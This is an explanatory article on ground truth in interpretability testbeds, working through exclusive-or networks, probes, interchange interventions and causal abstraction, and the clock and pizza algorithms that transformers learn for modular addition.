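# Task-level and mechanism-level ground truth in interpretability testbeds

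## What a planted testbed fixes and what it leaves open

Interpretability research tries to explain what trained neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. While the network processes an input, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. Nobody chose what these should stand for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an analysis behavioural if it looks only at the model's inputs and outputs. Mechanistic analysis examines activations and weights to find out how the model computes its output.

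Mechanistic explanations are hard to check. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, lists convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false, and cases where different methods explained the same phenomenon differently. Ordinary trained models have no known correct explanation that could settle such disagreements, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) says evaluation is difficult because of this lack of ground truth.

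A planted testbed is a network that an experimenter builds or trains to know in advance something that an interpretability method should recover. The experimenter may write the weights by hand, compile a program into weights (as Tracr does for small transformers), or train a network on a task whose definition is fully known. These procedures provide different kinds of ground truth. Training on a known task gives task-level ground truth, which is knowledge of the function and the quantities that define the task. Mechanism-level ground truth is knowledge of the network's internal variables, where it stores them, and the steps by which it computes its output.

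### Microscope AI

One proposed use of interpretability, which Chris Olah calls microscope AI, depends heavily on the explanations being right. evhub (2019) describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written when Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Developers train a predictive model on data and, instead of letting it act in the world, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned. People, or some automated process, then decide what to do based on those findings. The model is valuable for the knowledge inside it rather than for its outputs. In the post's example, Google Translate is a tool, while the corresponding microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the translation model.

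In an earlier essay, Olah compared neural networks to telescopes. We learn something about a telescope by looking through it, but what we learn about the stars is the remarkable part. He even held that understanding a model implies understanding the data it works on. If so, a good enough account of a model's internals supports a knowledge-extraction claim, meaning a claim about what the model has learned or about the world its training data describe.

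Olah himself doubts that microscopes can compete with agents (AI systems that take actions), and he ranks the idea last among four uses for interpretability. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) attributes part of the difficulty to the cost of keeping a human in the loop. This is affordable for a small number of high-quality decisions, such as those involved in directing a company or a research programme, but too expensive for large numbers of low-level decisions.

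Microscope AI, which means learning about the world by studying a model's internals, lacks a check that other uses of machine learning have. If a translation model translates well, its users don't need to know how. An interpretation of a model's internals often has no comparable test, because the aim is to learn something people didn't already know, and anyone who acts on a false interpretation acts on a false belief about the world. Olah hopes interpretability can work like compilation in reverse, turning a network into code that people can read, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel but faithful to the model. Faithfulness is the hard part, because many different programs produce the same outputs.

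### Two networks for exclusive-or

A testbed may fix the function a network computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. It may fix the encoding, meaning the form in which the network stores a quantity in its activations. It may also fix the algorithm, meaning which intermediate quantities the network computes and how it combines them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) places mechanistic interpretability at the vision scientist David Marr's "algorithmic level", between observable behaviour and the raw arithmetic of weights and activations.

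Choosing a training task determines only the function a network computes, and only on the inputs the task covers. Exclusive-or is small enough to show this completely. The exclusive-or of two bits x and y is 1 when exactly one is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two networks compute it, each with two hidden units, h1 and h2, that use the function relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

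- Network 1: h1 = relu(x + y), h2 = relu(x + y − 1), output = h1 − 2·h2
- Network 2: h1 = relu(x − y), h2 = relu(y − x), output = h1 + h2

| Input (x, y) | Exclusive-or | Network 1: h1, h2 | Network 1: output | Network 2: h1, h2 | Network 2: output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
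| (1, 1) | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks give the right answer on all four inputs, so no behavioural test on those inputs can separate them, but their hidden units hold different information. In network 1, h1 equals the number of active inputs. That number cannot be recovered from the hidden layer of network 2, where (0, 0) and (1, 1) both produce the hidden values 0, 0. Network 2's hidden layer does show which input is active when only one is, since h1 is 1 for (1, 0) and h2 is 1 for (0, 1). In network 1, both of those inputs produce the hidden values 1, 0, so the hidden layer does not distinguish them. The bit x, which is part of the definition of the task, cannot be recovered from the hidden layer of either network.

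Suppose an experimenter trains network 2 and uses it to test an interpretability method. The experimenter knows the task perfectly and expects the method to find the number of active inputs. The method correctly finds that no such quantity is present, but the experimenter marks it down because the answer key wrongly includes that quantity.

Task-level ground truth is enough for some purposes, such as testing how well a method helps predict what a model will do. The testbed *Pando* (2026) scores methods this way, using a known decision tree as exact behavioural ground truth. It would be unfair to score the methods on whether they found the tree's branches in the activations, because a model can agree with the tree on every input without computing its branches.

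The two exclusive-or networks can give different outputs when the inputs are not bits. On (2, 0), network 1 has h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 and outputs 0, while network 2 has h1 = 2 and h2 = 0 and outputs 2. On (½, ½), they output 1 and 0. Network 2 computes the distance between x and y for any inputs. Network 1's output depends only on x + y for non-negative inputs, rising until the total reaches 1 and then falling. Someone who studied network 2 to learn about the task would therefore conclude that the answer depends on whether the inputs differ, while someone who studied network 1 would conclude that it depends on whether their total is one, although the training data support both conclusions equally.

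Unusual inputs can't always expose a difference in mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feed-forward chain whose responses have exactly the same statistics as the network's at a fixed delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay can't tell the two apart, however many trials are run. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials to reach the same odds.

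### Reading activations and replacing them

Researchers usually look inside a network first with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. In network 1, h1 equals the number of active inputs, so a linear probe can read that number directly. In network 2, a linear probe can distinguish x alone being active from y alone being active, because h1 − h2 is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. But no probe, however complex, can read the number of active inputs from network 2, because two input combinations with different numbers of active inputs produce identical activations.

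A probe requires labels, so it can find only what someone thought to label. Its results are also only correlational. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so the survey recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and then testing them with interventions.

The most important intervention here is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces some of its activations with their values from a source input, and lets the computation finish. In network 2, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), the base run gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 1. Replacing h1 with its source value of 1 while h2 stays at 1 makes the output 2, which counts as "on" with a threshold of 0.5.

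Whether "on" is the right result depends on the hypothesis under test. Suppose the hypothesis is that network 2 computes A, "x and not y", and B, "y and not x", and then outputs "A or B". Comparing the network with this algorithm requires an alignment map, a rule that matches parts of the activations to variables of the algorithm. Here h1 stands for A and h2 for B, with 1 as true and 0 as false, and an output above 0.5 counts as on. The intervention makes A true while B is already true, so the algorithm's output is on, which matches the network's output.

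A second hypothesis replaces the last step with "A exclusive-or B". It makes the same predictions on ordinary inputs, because A and B are never both true. The intervention makes both true, so the second hypothesis predicts off, but the network's output is on. The swap therefore distinguishes two algorithms that behave identically on the four inputs. Across the sixteen possible pairs of base and source for a swap of h1, "A or B" predicts every result correctly, and "A exclusive-or B" predicts fifteen, or 94 per cent. Its one failure is on the only pair that distinguishes the two algorithms.

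The scores also depend on the threshold. If an output counted as on only between 0.5 and 1.5, the ordinary inputs would give the same results as before, but the swapped run would now count as off, so the second algorithm would score sixteen and the first fifteen. An answer key for the mechanism therefore has to include the alignment map as well as the list of steps.

Causal abstraction is the general form of this test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it for a network L, an algorithm H and an alignment map, with τ as the translation from network values to algorithm values that the map provides. H is an abstraction of L if, for every input x and every intervention that sets some internal variables I to values i,

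τ(L[I ← i](x)) = H[τ(I ← i)](τ(x)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome (left side) must give the same result as translating the input and the intervention first and then running the algorithm (right side). Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that if the base and the source are always the same input, this measure reduces to ordinary task accuracy, so checking the function is the special case in which the swap changes nothing.

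In Network 1, a probe reads the number of active inputs from h1 without error, but the algorithm "answer on if the count is one" fails under intervention when its variable "count" is aligned with h1 alone. Putting h1 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0) gives an output of 2 − 0 = 2, which reads as on, whereas a count of two should give off. This alignment gets eleven of the sixteen pairs right. Aligning the count with h1 and h2 together gets all sixteen right, because the network's later computation takes the count from both units.

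A different algorithm also fits network 1 perfectly. In this algorithm, h1 stands for "at least one input is active" (true whenever h1 is 1 or more), h2 stands for "both are active", and the answer is "at least one but not both". Swapping either unit, or both from different sources, always gives the result the algorithm predicts. The counting description merges the two units into one variable, while this one keeps them separate and merges the values 1 and 2 of h1. Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that merging variables, merging values and ignoring some variables are together enough to build any alignment. The definition does not single out one of the resulting alignments, and other authors have proved that alignments need not be unique.

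What a unit represents depends on the rest of the network. One of their worked examples contains the same two hidden units as network 2, relu(x − y) and relu(y − x), plus a third, relu(x + y). The output is half the sum of all three, which equals the larger of two positive numbers x and y. One can ignore the third unit and merge the other two into a single yes-or-no variable, "x is at least y", which selects x or y as the output. The two units compare magnitudes here, whereas in network 2 they marked the single active input.

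In all these cases each variable occupied whole units, but a variable can also be spread across several units, so a researcher can have the right algorithm and still be wrong about how the network encodes it. In *Finding Alignments*, Geiger and colleagues describe a network that computes the "and" of two bits without error. It rotates the input by 20 degrees, adds the two rotated values and subtracts 1.8, and a result above 0 means true. The obvious algorithm copies the two bits into two variables and then takes their "and". Suppose a researcher tests this algorithm by aligning each variable with one hidden unit, then replaces the first unit's value on the base input (0, 1) with its value on the source input (1, 1). The base's hidden values are about −0.34 and 0.94, and the source supplies 0.60 for the first unit. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or false, but the algorithm predicts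 true because both of its bits are now true. A researcher who stopped there would reject the algorithm. But if the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction for every pair of inputs, which shows that the algorithm was right and the first test had aligned its variables with the wrong coordinates.

Their method, distributed alignment search, learns such a rotation by gradient descent. A perfect score does not show whether the network stores a variable itself or only the information needed to compute it. They fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. The search found an alignment with 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy for a variable meaning "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed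 that the aligned activations held the identities of the two words, with no separate value for the relation. A network that they trained to compare pairs of objects for equality also reached 100 per cent, but its stored relation did not decompose into the identities of the objects.

Many explanations of larger models name only the parts that matter. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that contributes to a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components or stored quantities, and its edges carry information between them. Networks with the same function can have circuits of different sizes. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks on running parity, a sequential version of exclusive-or in which the network outputs, after each bit, whether the number of ones so far is odd. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. For each network, the researchers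 looked for the smallest set of hidden units whose values, when copied from a run on another sequence, carried over that sequence's parity more than 90 per cent of the time. The set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

This is good evidence that accuracy does not determine the circuit. It is weaker evidence that accuracy does not determine the algorithm, because a network that spreads the parity over four units may run the same algorithm as one that stores it in two. The sizes also depend on the 90 per cent threshold.

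### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the dominant architecture behind modern language models, and the more elaborate testbeds use it too. It receives a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or, in a toy task, symbols such as numbers or moves in a game. The embedding assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. From then on the model keeps one such vector for each position in the sequence and changes it only by adding to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as

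h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the embedding and each layer contributes the output of an attention module and of an MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each attention module has several heads that work in parallel. A head uses the residual stream to compute a query for the current position, and a key and a value for every position it can draw on. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight that position receives. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the current position.

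The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a function such as relu, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The exclusive-or networks have the same form but are smaller, so everything that was undetermined about their two hidden units can also be undetermined about the thousands of units in an MLP layer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for each possible output. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Components only add to the stream, so a quantity that one layer writes stays there unless a later component cancels it. A probe can therefore read the quantity at a depth where no later component uses it.

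## Modular addition: the clock and pizza algorithms

Addition modulo p wraps around to zero at p, as the hours on a clock face do, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. A p-by-p table of answers defines the task completely and so provides full task-level ground truth, but it does not specify how a network computes them. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 7 comes after 6, so training has to produce both an encoding of the numbers and a way to combine them.

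### A transformer that adds on circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The transformer has four attention heads and 512 MLP units. It receives three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and produces 113 logits at the equals sign. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon fitted its training pairs but failed on the others. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

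They then worked out an algorithm from the weights. The embedding places each number a at the angle wa on a circle, by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. Attention and the MLP combine the points for a and b into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). For every candidate answer c, the output matrices then compute

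cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. One frequency alone leaves close runners-up: at k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores separates it clearly from the right one. The network adds five such waves.

Fourier analysis splits any pattern over the 113 numbers into waves of 56 possible frequencies. In the embeddings, only six of these had more than negligible strength, and later parts of the network used five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five, reproduced the matrix that maps the MLP activations to the logits, with an error under 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. Along those directions, multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the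 MLP activations. For 433 of the 512 MLP units, sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

Nanda and colleagues also removed every component of the logits outside the five key frequencies, which reduced the loss (the penalty that training minimises) by 70 per cent. Removing any one of the key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing the ten directions from the MLP activations raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, showed the same pattern, each with three or four key frequencies that differed from network to network. Barez and colleagues still describe this work as recovering the learned algorithm.

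The evidence is strongest for the start and the end of the computation. In the middle, a network has to multiply sines by cosines. An attention head can do this because it multiplies its attention weight by the value it copies, and both can vary with the input. Two of the four heads did so, at k = 35 and k = 52. The other two had attention weights that summed to one and almost identical values, so together they passed on the sum of the two embeddings. The MLP therefore largely had to produce the right quantities for the other three frequencies. The measurements show that the MLP outputs these quantities, but not how it computes them. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that the analysis treats the MLP as a black box.

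The same network also changed its mechanism during training without changing its answers on the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies from the logits at earlier stages of training and measured the loss on the training pairs. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised its answers and did not use these frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, removing them raised this loss more and more, while the intact network's loss stayed flat on both training and test pairs. Test loss dropped only after that, as the network lost its memorised solution.

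### The clock: multiplying to add angles

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the clock and described another, the pizza, which networks of nearly the same design learn instead. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, using 80 per cent of the 3,481 pairs for training. Model A has constant attention, meaning that every position receives the same fixed weight whatever the tokens are, while Model B has ordinary learned attention. According to the paper's analysis, Model A learns the pizza algorithm and Model B the clock, although the first sentence of the paper's fourth section swaps the two labels. Later work disputes that the two are separate algorithms.

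Both algorithms start by placing a and b on a circle, and both finish by comparing a computed vector with each candidate's position, (cos(wc), sin(wc)). In between, the clock multiplies components of the two embeddings and adds the products:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The result is a point on the same circle at the angle w(a+b), and the logit for c is cos(w(a+b−c)).

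With p = 12 and k = 1, each number is 30 degrees from the next. For 8 + 6, the number 8 lies at 240 degrees, stored as (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 lies at 180 degrees, stored as (−1, 0). The products give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The logit for 2 is 1. The neighbouring answers 1 and 3 have logits of 0.87, and 8, directly opposite 2 on the circle, has a logit of −1.

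The pair 1 + 7 works equally well. Its points, at 30 and 210 degrees, are opposite each other, and the products give (−0.5, −0.87), the position of 8. In an exact clock, the correct answer always gets a logit of 1, however far apart the inputs are.

### The pizza: averaging and taking absolute values

Constant attention can add two embeddings but can't multiply them. The pizza therefore takes the midpoint m of the two embedded points, which is

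m = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The midpoint lies inside the circle. Its direction depends on half the summed angle, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. For 8 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43). It is 0.87 from the centre, at an angle of 210 degrees, which is half the sum of 240 and 180.

The midpoint for 1 + 1 lies at 30 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre, although the answer is also 2. In general, all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. Each line runs through a pair of opposite slices, which give the pizza algorithm its name. To find the answer, the network has to determine which line the midpoint is on, regardless of its side of the centre.

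Absolute values do this, because they are the same for m and −m. The appendix to *The Clock and the Pizza* uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which turns half the summed angle into the whole. Writing x and y for the two coordinates of the midpoint gives

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b))

(|x+y| − |x−y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · sin(w(a+b)).

Comparing these two values with the position of c, as in the clock, gives the pizza's logit:

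|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

For 8 + 6, the left-hand sides are 0.32 and 0.61, and the right-hand sides are 0.43 and 0.75. The approximation is rough, but the vector (0.32, 0.61) points to about 63 degrees, so the nearest position is still that of 2, at 60 degrees. The formula gives a logit of 0.87 for 2 and 0.75 for both 1 and 3.

A relu layer can easily compute absolute values, since |v| = relu(v) + relu(−v), and Network 2 in the exclusive-or example computes |x − y| this way. Trained pizza networks use many more than four absolute values. Yip and colleagues found that each MLP unit responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction and contributes most to answers at twice that angle. The directions are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over all units approximates an integral, with each unit supplying one rectangle under the curve. The integral equals ⅔·cos(w(a+b−c)),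 which the network scales by the midpoint's distance from the centre. This explains how the MLP doubles the angle, a step that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed in their networks by trying all inputs.

The pizza algorithm fails on 1 + 7. The points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre and every logit is 0. The pairs 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have the same midpoint but different answers, so no later computation from that midpoint can recover the correct answer.

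| Pair (p = 12, k = 1) | Correct answer | Clock's logit for it | Pizza's midpoint | Pizza's logit for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | (−0.75, −0.43) | 0.87 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

### How several circles repair the pizza

Adding pizzas at other frequencies helps when p is odd, because no two numbers are then exactly opposite, and two that are nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. Model A's three main circles have k = 17, 3 and 44. For two inputs that differ by 26, the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is 0.03 on the first circle, 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third. If the circles have equal weight, the total for the correct answer is 0.90, slightly more than the 0.82 for the best wrong answers.

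Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in Model A's embeddings. With one circle, accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and it dropped to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. The paper reports accuracy with three circles as 91.4 per cent in the main text but 99.7 per cent in a footnote.

For p = 12, adding more pizzas of the same kind doesn't solve 1 + 7. Odd frequencies again give a factor of 0. Even frequencies give a factor of 1, but they put 2 and 8 at the same point, so the two answers tie. Model A also contained a different kind of circle, which the paper calls an accompanying pizza, that can break the tie. It places the two inputs on a circle at twice the original frequency, takes their midpoint, reverses its sign, and compares it with the positions of the answers at the original frequency. Its logit is −cos(w(a−b))·cos(w(a+b−c)).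 On the doubled circle, 1 and 7 both lie at 60 degrees, and so does their midpoint. The minus sign makes the logit highest on the opposite side, at 240 degrees, where 8 lies on the original circle.

These extra circles mattered little in the trained Model A. Accuracy was 16.7 per cent with them alone, and removing them lowered it only from 100 to 99.7 per cent. In other networks they can change the logits substantially. If the accompanying pizza has a weight of about 0.42, the combined factor multiplying cos(w(a+b−c)) stays between 0.42 and 0.72 for every input pair, instead of ranging from 0 to 1. The logits then look almost like a clock's, although the network has only averaged embeddings and taken absolute values. Yip and colleagues had noticed this resemblance in supposed pizza networks and traced it to secondary frequencies at twice each main frequency.

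### Telling the two apart

Clock and pizza networks give the same answers, so Zhong and colleagues devised two metrics that draw on more than the answers.

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the first embedding affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the second. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding gives the rate at which the logit changes with each component of that embedding. The metric is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. In a pizza, the logits depend only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and the score is 100 per cent. In a clock, the gradient for each embedding depends on the other embedding. Differentiating the clock's logit on a single circle gives a similarity of cos(w(a−b)), which is 0.5 for 8 + 6 and −1 for 1 + 7.

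Distance irrelevance looks at the logit of the correct answer. It compares how much this logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b with how much it varies over all pairs:

distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation within each difference) / (standard deviation over all pairs).

In an exact pizza, the difference fully determines the correct logit, so the numerator and the score are both 0. A score near 1 means the logit barely depends on the difference. The paper gives typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks.

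| Metric | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (learned attention) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The metrics are more direct evidence for the pizza algorithm than for the clock. An exact clock would give every correct answer the same logit, so its distance irrelevance would be zero divided by zero. Model B's 0.85 therefore describes variation that the clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues found that, on a single circle, this variation followed a + b, and they suspect that the final comparison with the candidate answers is imperfect. An exact clock's gradient symmetricity would also average zero over all pairs, so Model B's 33.36 per cent suggests that it does something besides multiplying. The paper treats low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a pizza and uses high gradient symmetricity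 only to rule out a clock.

The researchers also compared the two formulas with Model A's logits. They isolated each of its three main circles in turn and computed all 59 × 59 × 59 logits. On each circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The clock formula's score is not evidence for a clock, because the formulas differ only by a factor between 0 and 1, and the clock formula would explain about 80 per cent of the variance even in exact pizza logits. The clock waves that Nanda and colleagues fitted to their own network's logits explained 95 per cent, which is more than they would for a plain pizza, but a pizza with well-weighted accompanying circles could reach 99 per cent.

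Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm partly by its logits, which give only limited evidence about the mechanism. They prove that any symmetric weighted sum of the sines and cosines of two angles contains the factor cos((difference of the angles)/2), so many circuits that start by adding the embeddings will share the pizza's output pattern. For this reason they treat the pattern, rather than a particular circuit, as the pizza's defining feature. "Pizza" therefore refers to a family of mechanisms, and knowing that a network belongs to it doesn't tell us which absolute values the network computes or in which units.

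### Changing the strength of attention

Models A and B are the ends of a scale. To train networks in between, Zhong and colleagues introduced the attention rate α. If M is the matrix of learned attention weights and J is a matrix of ones, the network uses

αM + (1 − α)J.

When the attention rate α is 0, attention is constant, and when it is 1, attention works as usual. The researchers trained one-layer transformers with attention rates drawn uniformly from this range, first at a width (the length of the embedding vector) of 128 and then at widths between 32 and 512. Networks with circular embeddings mostly used the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high rates.

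The boundary between pizza and clock networks was nearly linear in attention rate and width, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become clocks. The paper attributes this to extra width strengthening the linear layers more than attention, because an attention weight remains a single number however long the vectors are. The researchers drew the boundary by statistical classification, with cut-offs at 98 per cent gradient symmetricity and 0.6 distance irrelevance, so its exact position depends on those choices. The shift from pizza to clock also appeared when they replaced ReLU with a smoother function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings or added an equals sign.

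The architecture makes one algorithm more likely but does not determine which one a network learns. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues obtained a network with a width of 1,024 and fully learned attention that used the pizza algorithm. Its gradient symmetricity was 99.5 per cent and its distance irrelevance was 0.156. In another network with learned attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

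Some networks had scores between the typical values. The paper suggests that these may be mixtures, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. A single score for the whole network can't confirm this, because a network that uses both algorithms could have the same average as one that uses a single intermediate algorithm. A researcher would have to examine each circle separately to distinguish the two cases.

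*The Clock and the Pizza* is now a standard citation for the claim that one task can have several learned solutions. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the analysis to modular multiplication, cites it for this claim.

### Networks without circles

Most of the networks in these experiments did not clearly implement either the clock or the pizza algorithm. Among the one-layer transformers that reached 100 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34.31 per cent had circular embeddings. The share was 9.95 per cent with two layers, 11.55 per cent with three and 6.08 per cent with four. In some of the other networks, the embeddings of the numbers lay along a line in a rearranged order, and in others they formed looping three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks to future study.

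The percentages depend on a strict test of circularity. The test takes the four directions in which the embeddings vary most, scores how closely each follows a single cosine wave, and requires the scores to average at least 99.5 per cent. If two circles are nearly the same size, the standard method for finding these directions can mix their axes, and the network then fails the test even though its embeddings contain circles. Some of the networks that failed may be clocks or pizzas. The one-layer sample also covers the whole range of attention rates, so 34.31 per cent isn't an estimate of the share among ordinary transformers.

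In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, most of the networks that solved modular addition failed the test for two-dimensional circular structure. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls such structure "a robust empirical regularity" of the task and lists Zhong and colleagues among its sources.

### If a method reported "clock" every time

Suppose an interpretability method returned "clock" for all of these networks. That answer would be largely right for Model B. For Model A, it would be right that the numbers lie on circles, whose frequencies the method could correctly identify, and that the network's last step compares a vector with the position of every candidate answer. It would be wrong about how the network computes that vector, and therefore about which inputs are difficult. It would imply that a single circle works equally well for all differences between a and b, but Model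 A's accuracy with one circle fell to zero at some differences.

A poorly chosen interchange intervention would not catch the mistake. In a one-layer transformer, the residual stream at the last position after attention determines all the logits. If a researcher aligned the variable "a + b modulo 59" with that whole stream and swapped it between runs, a network that adds correctly would always output the source run's answer, whether it used the clock or the pizza algorithm, and interchange intervention accuracy would be 100 per cent. A better test would swap one circle at a time and record the logits. If the source pair is nearly opposite on that circle, the circle's contribution should almost vanish under the pizza formula but move to the new answer at full strength under the clock formula.

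In a mixed network, "clock" would be true of some circles and false of others. In a network without circular embeddings, only the report's claim that the network adds modulo 59 would be known to be right. Scoring against the task alone would still give the method full marks on every network. Scoring against the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found would wrongly penalise a method that correctly identified the pizza algorithm in Model A. The wide network with fully learned attention also learned the pizza algorithm, so an experimenter can't infer the right answer key from the architecture and has to establish the mechanism separately for each trained network.

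## Later disputes over what arithmetic networks compute

Zhong and colleagues published the weights of Model A and Model B, their examples of the "pizza" and "clock" algorithms. In 2025 other researchers downloaded both networks and concluded that they work the same way. Both groups accept that the networks add modulo 59 and place the numbers on circles, but they disagree about what happens between the circles and the logits, and about how much two networks can differ there and still count as running the same algorithm.

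### One template for clocks and pizzas

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the clock and the pizza as two implementations of one abstract algorithm. They compare the two to programs for breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a set of linked points, where one program uses a linked list and the other a queue. The compiled code differs, but both programs follow the same strategy.

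For modular addition, the proposed strategy approximates the Chinese remainder theorem. When the modulus p is 12, the theorem implies that a number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. The answer to 8 + 6 has remainder 2 in both cases. The numbers with remainder 2 on division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, those with remainder 2 on division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10, and only 2 is in both sets. Each of these evenly spaced sets is called a coset.

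A wave followed by relu can pick out a coset. At frequency 4, cos(2π·4a/12) equals 1 when a is 0, 3, 6 or 9 and −0.5 otherwise, so relu turns everything outside that coset into 0. A prime modulus such as 13 doesn't divide into smaller cosets of this kind, but the same frequency gives a similar pattern:

| a | 0 | 3 and 10 | 6 and 7 | 4 and 9 | all others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cos(2π·4a/13) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 | negative |

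The positive values still include 0, 3, 6 and 9, along with 10, 7 and 4, which lie 3, 6 and 9 below 13. McCracken and colleagues call this an approximate coset, meaning the numbers within a few equal steps of a centre (here, steps of 3). The wave weakens with each step from the centre.

They model the units in a network's first layer as "simple neurons". Each has a single frequency and receives one cosine wave from a that peaks at some number s_A, and one from b that peaks at s_B. It raises the logits most for answers close in phase to s_A + s_B at that frequency. Together, units with the same frequency and different peaks raise the logits most for an approximate coset around the right answer. Units at other frequencies do the same for other approximate cosets, and only the right answer lies near the centre of all of them.

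To estimate how many frequencies this takes, the paper models each candidate's logit as the sum of m equally strong cosine waves with random frequencies, all peaking at the right answer. The right answer then scores m. With probability at least ρ, it leads every other candidate by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

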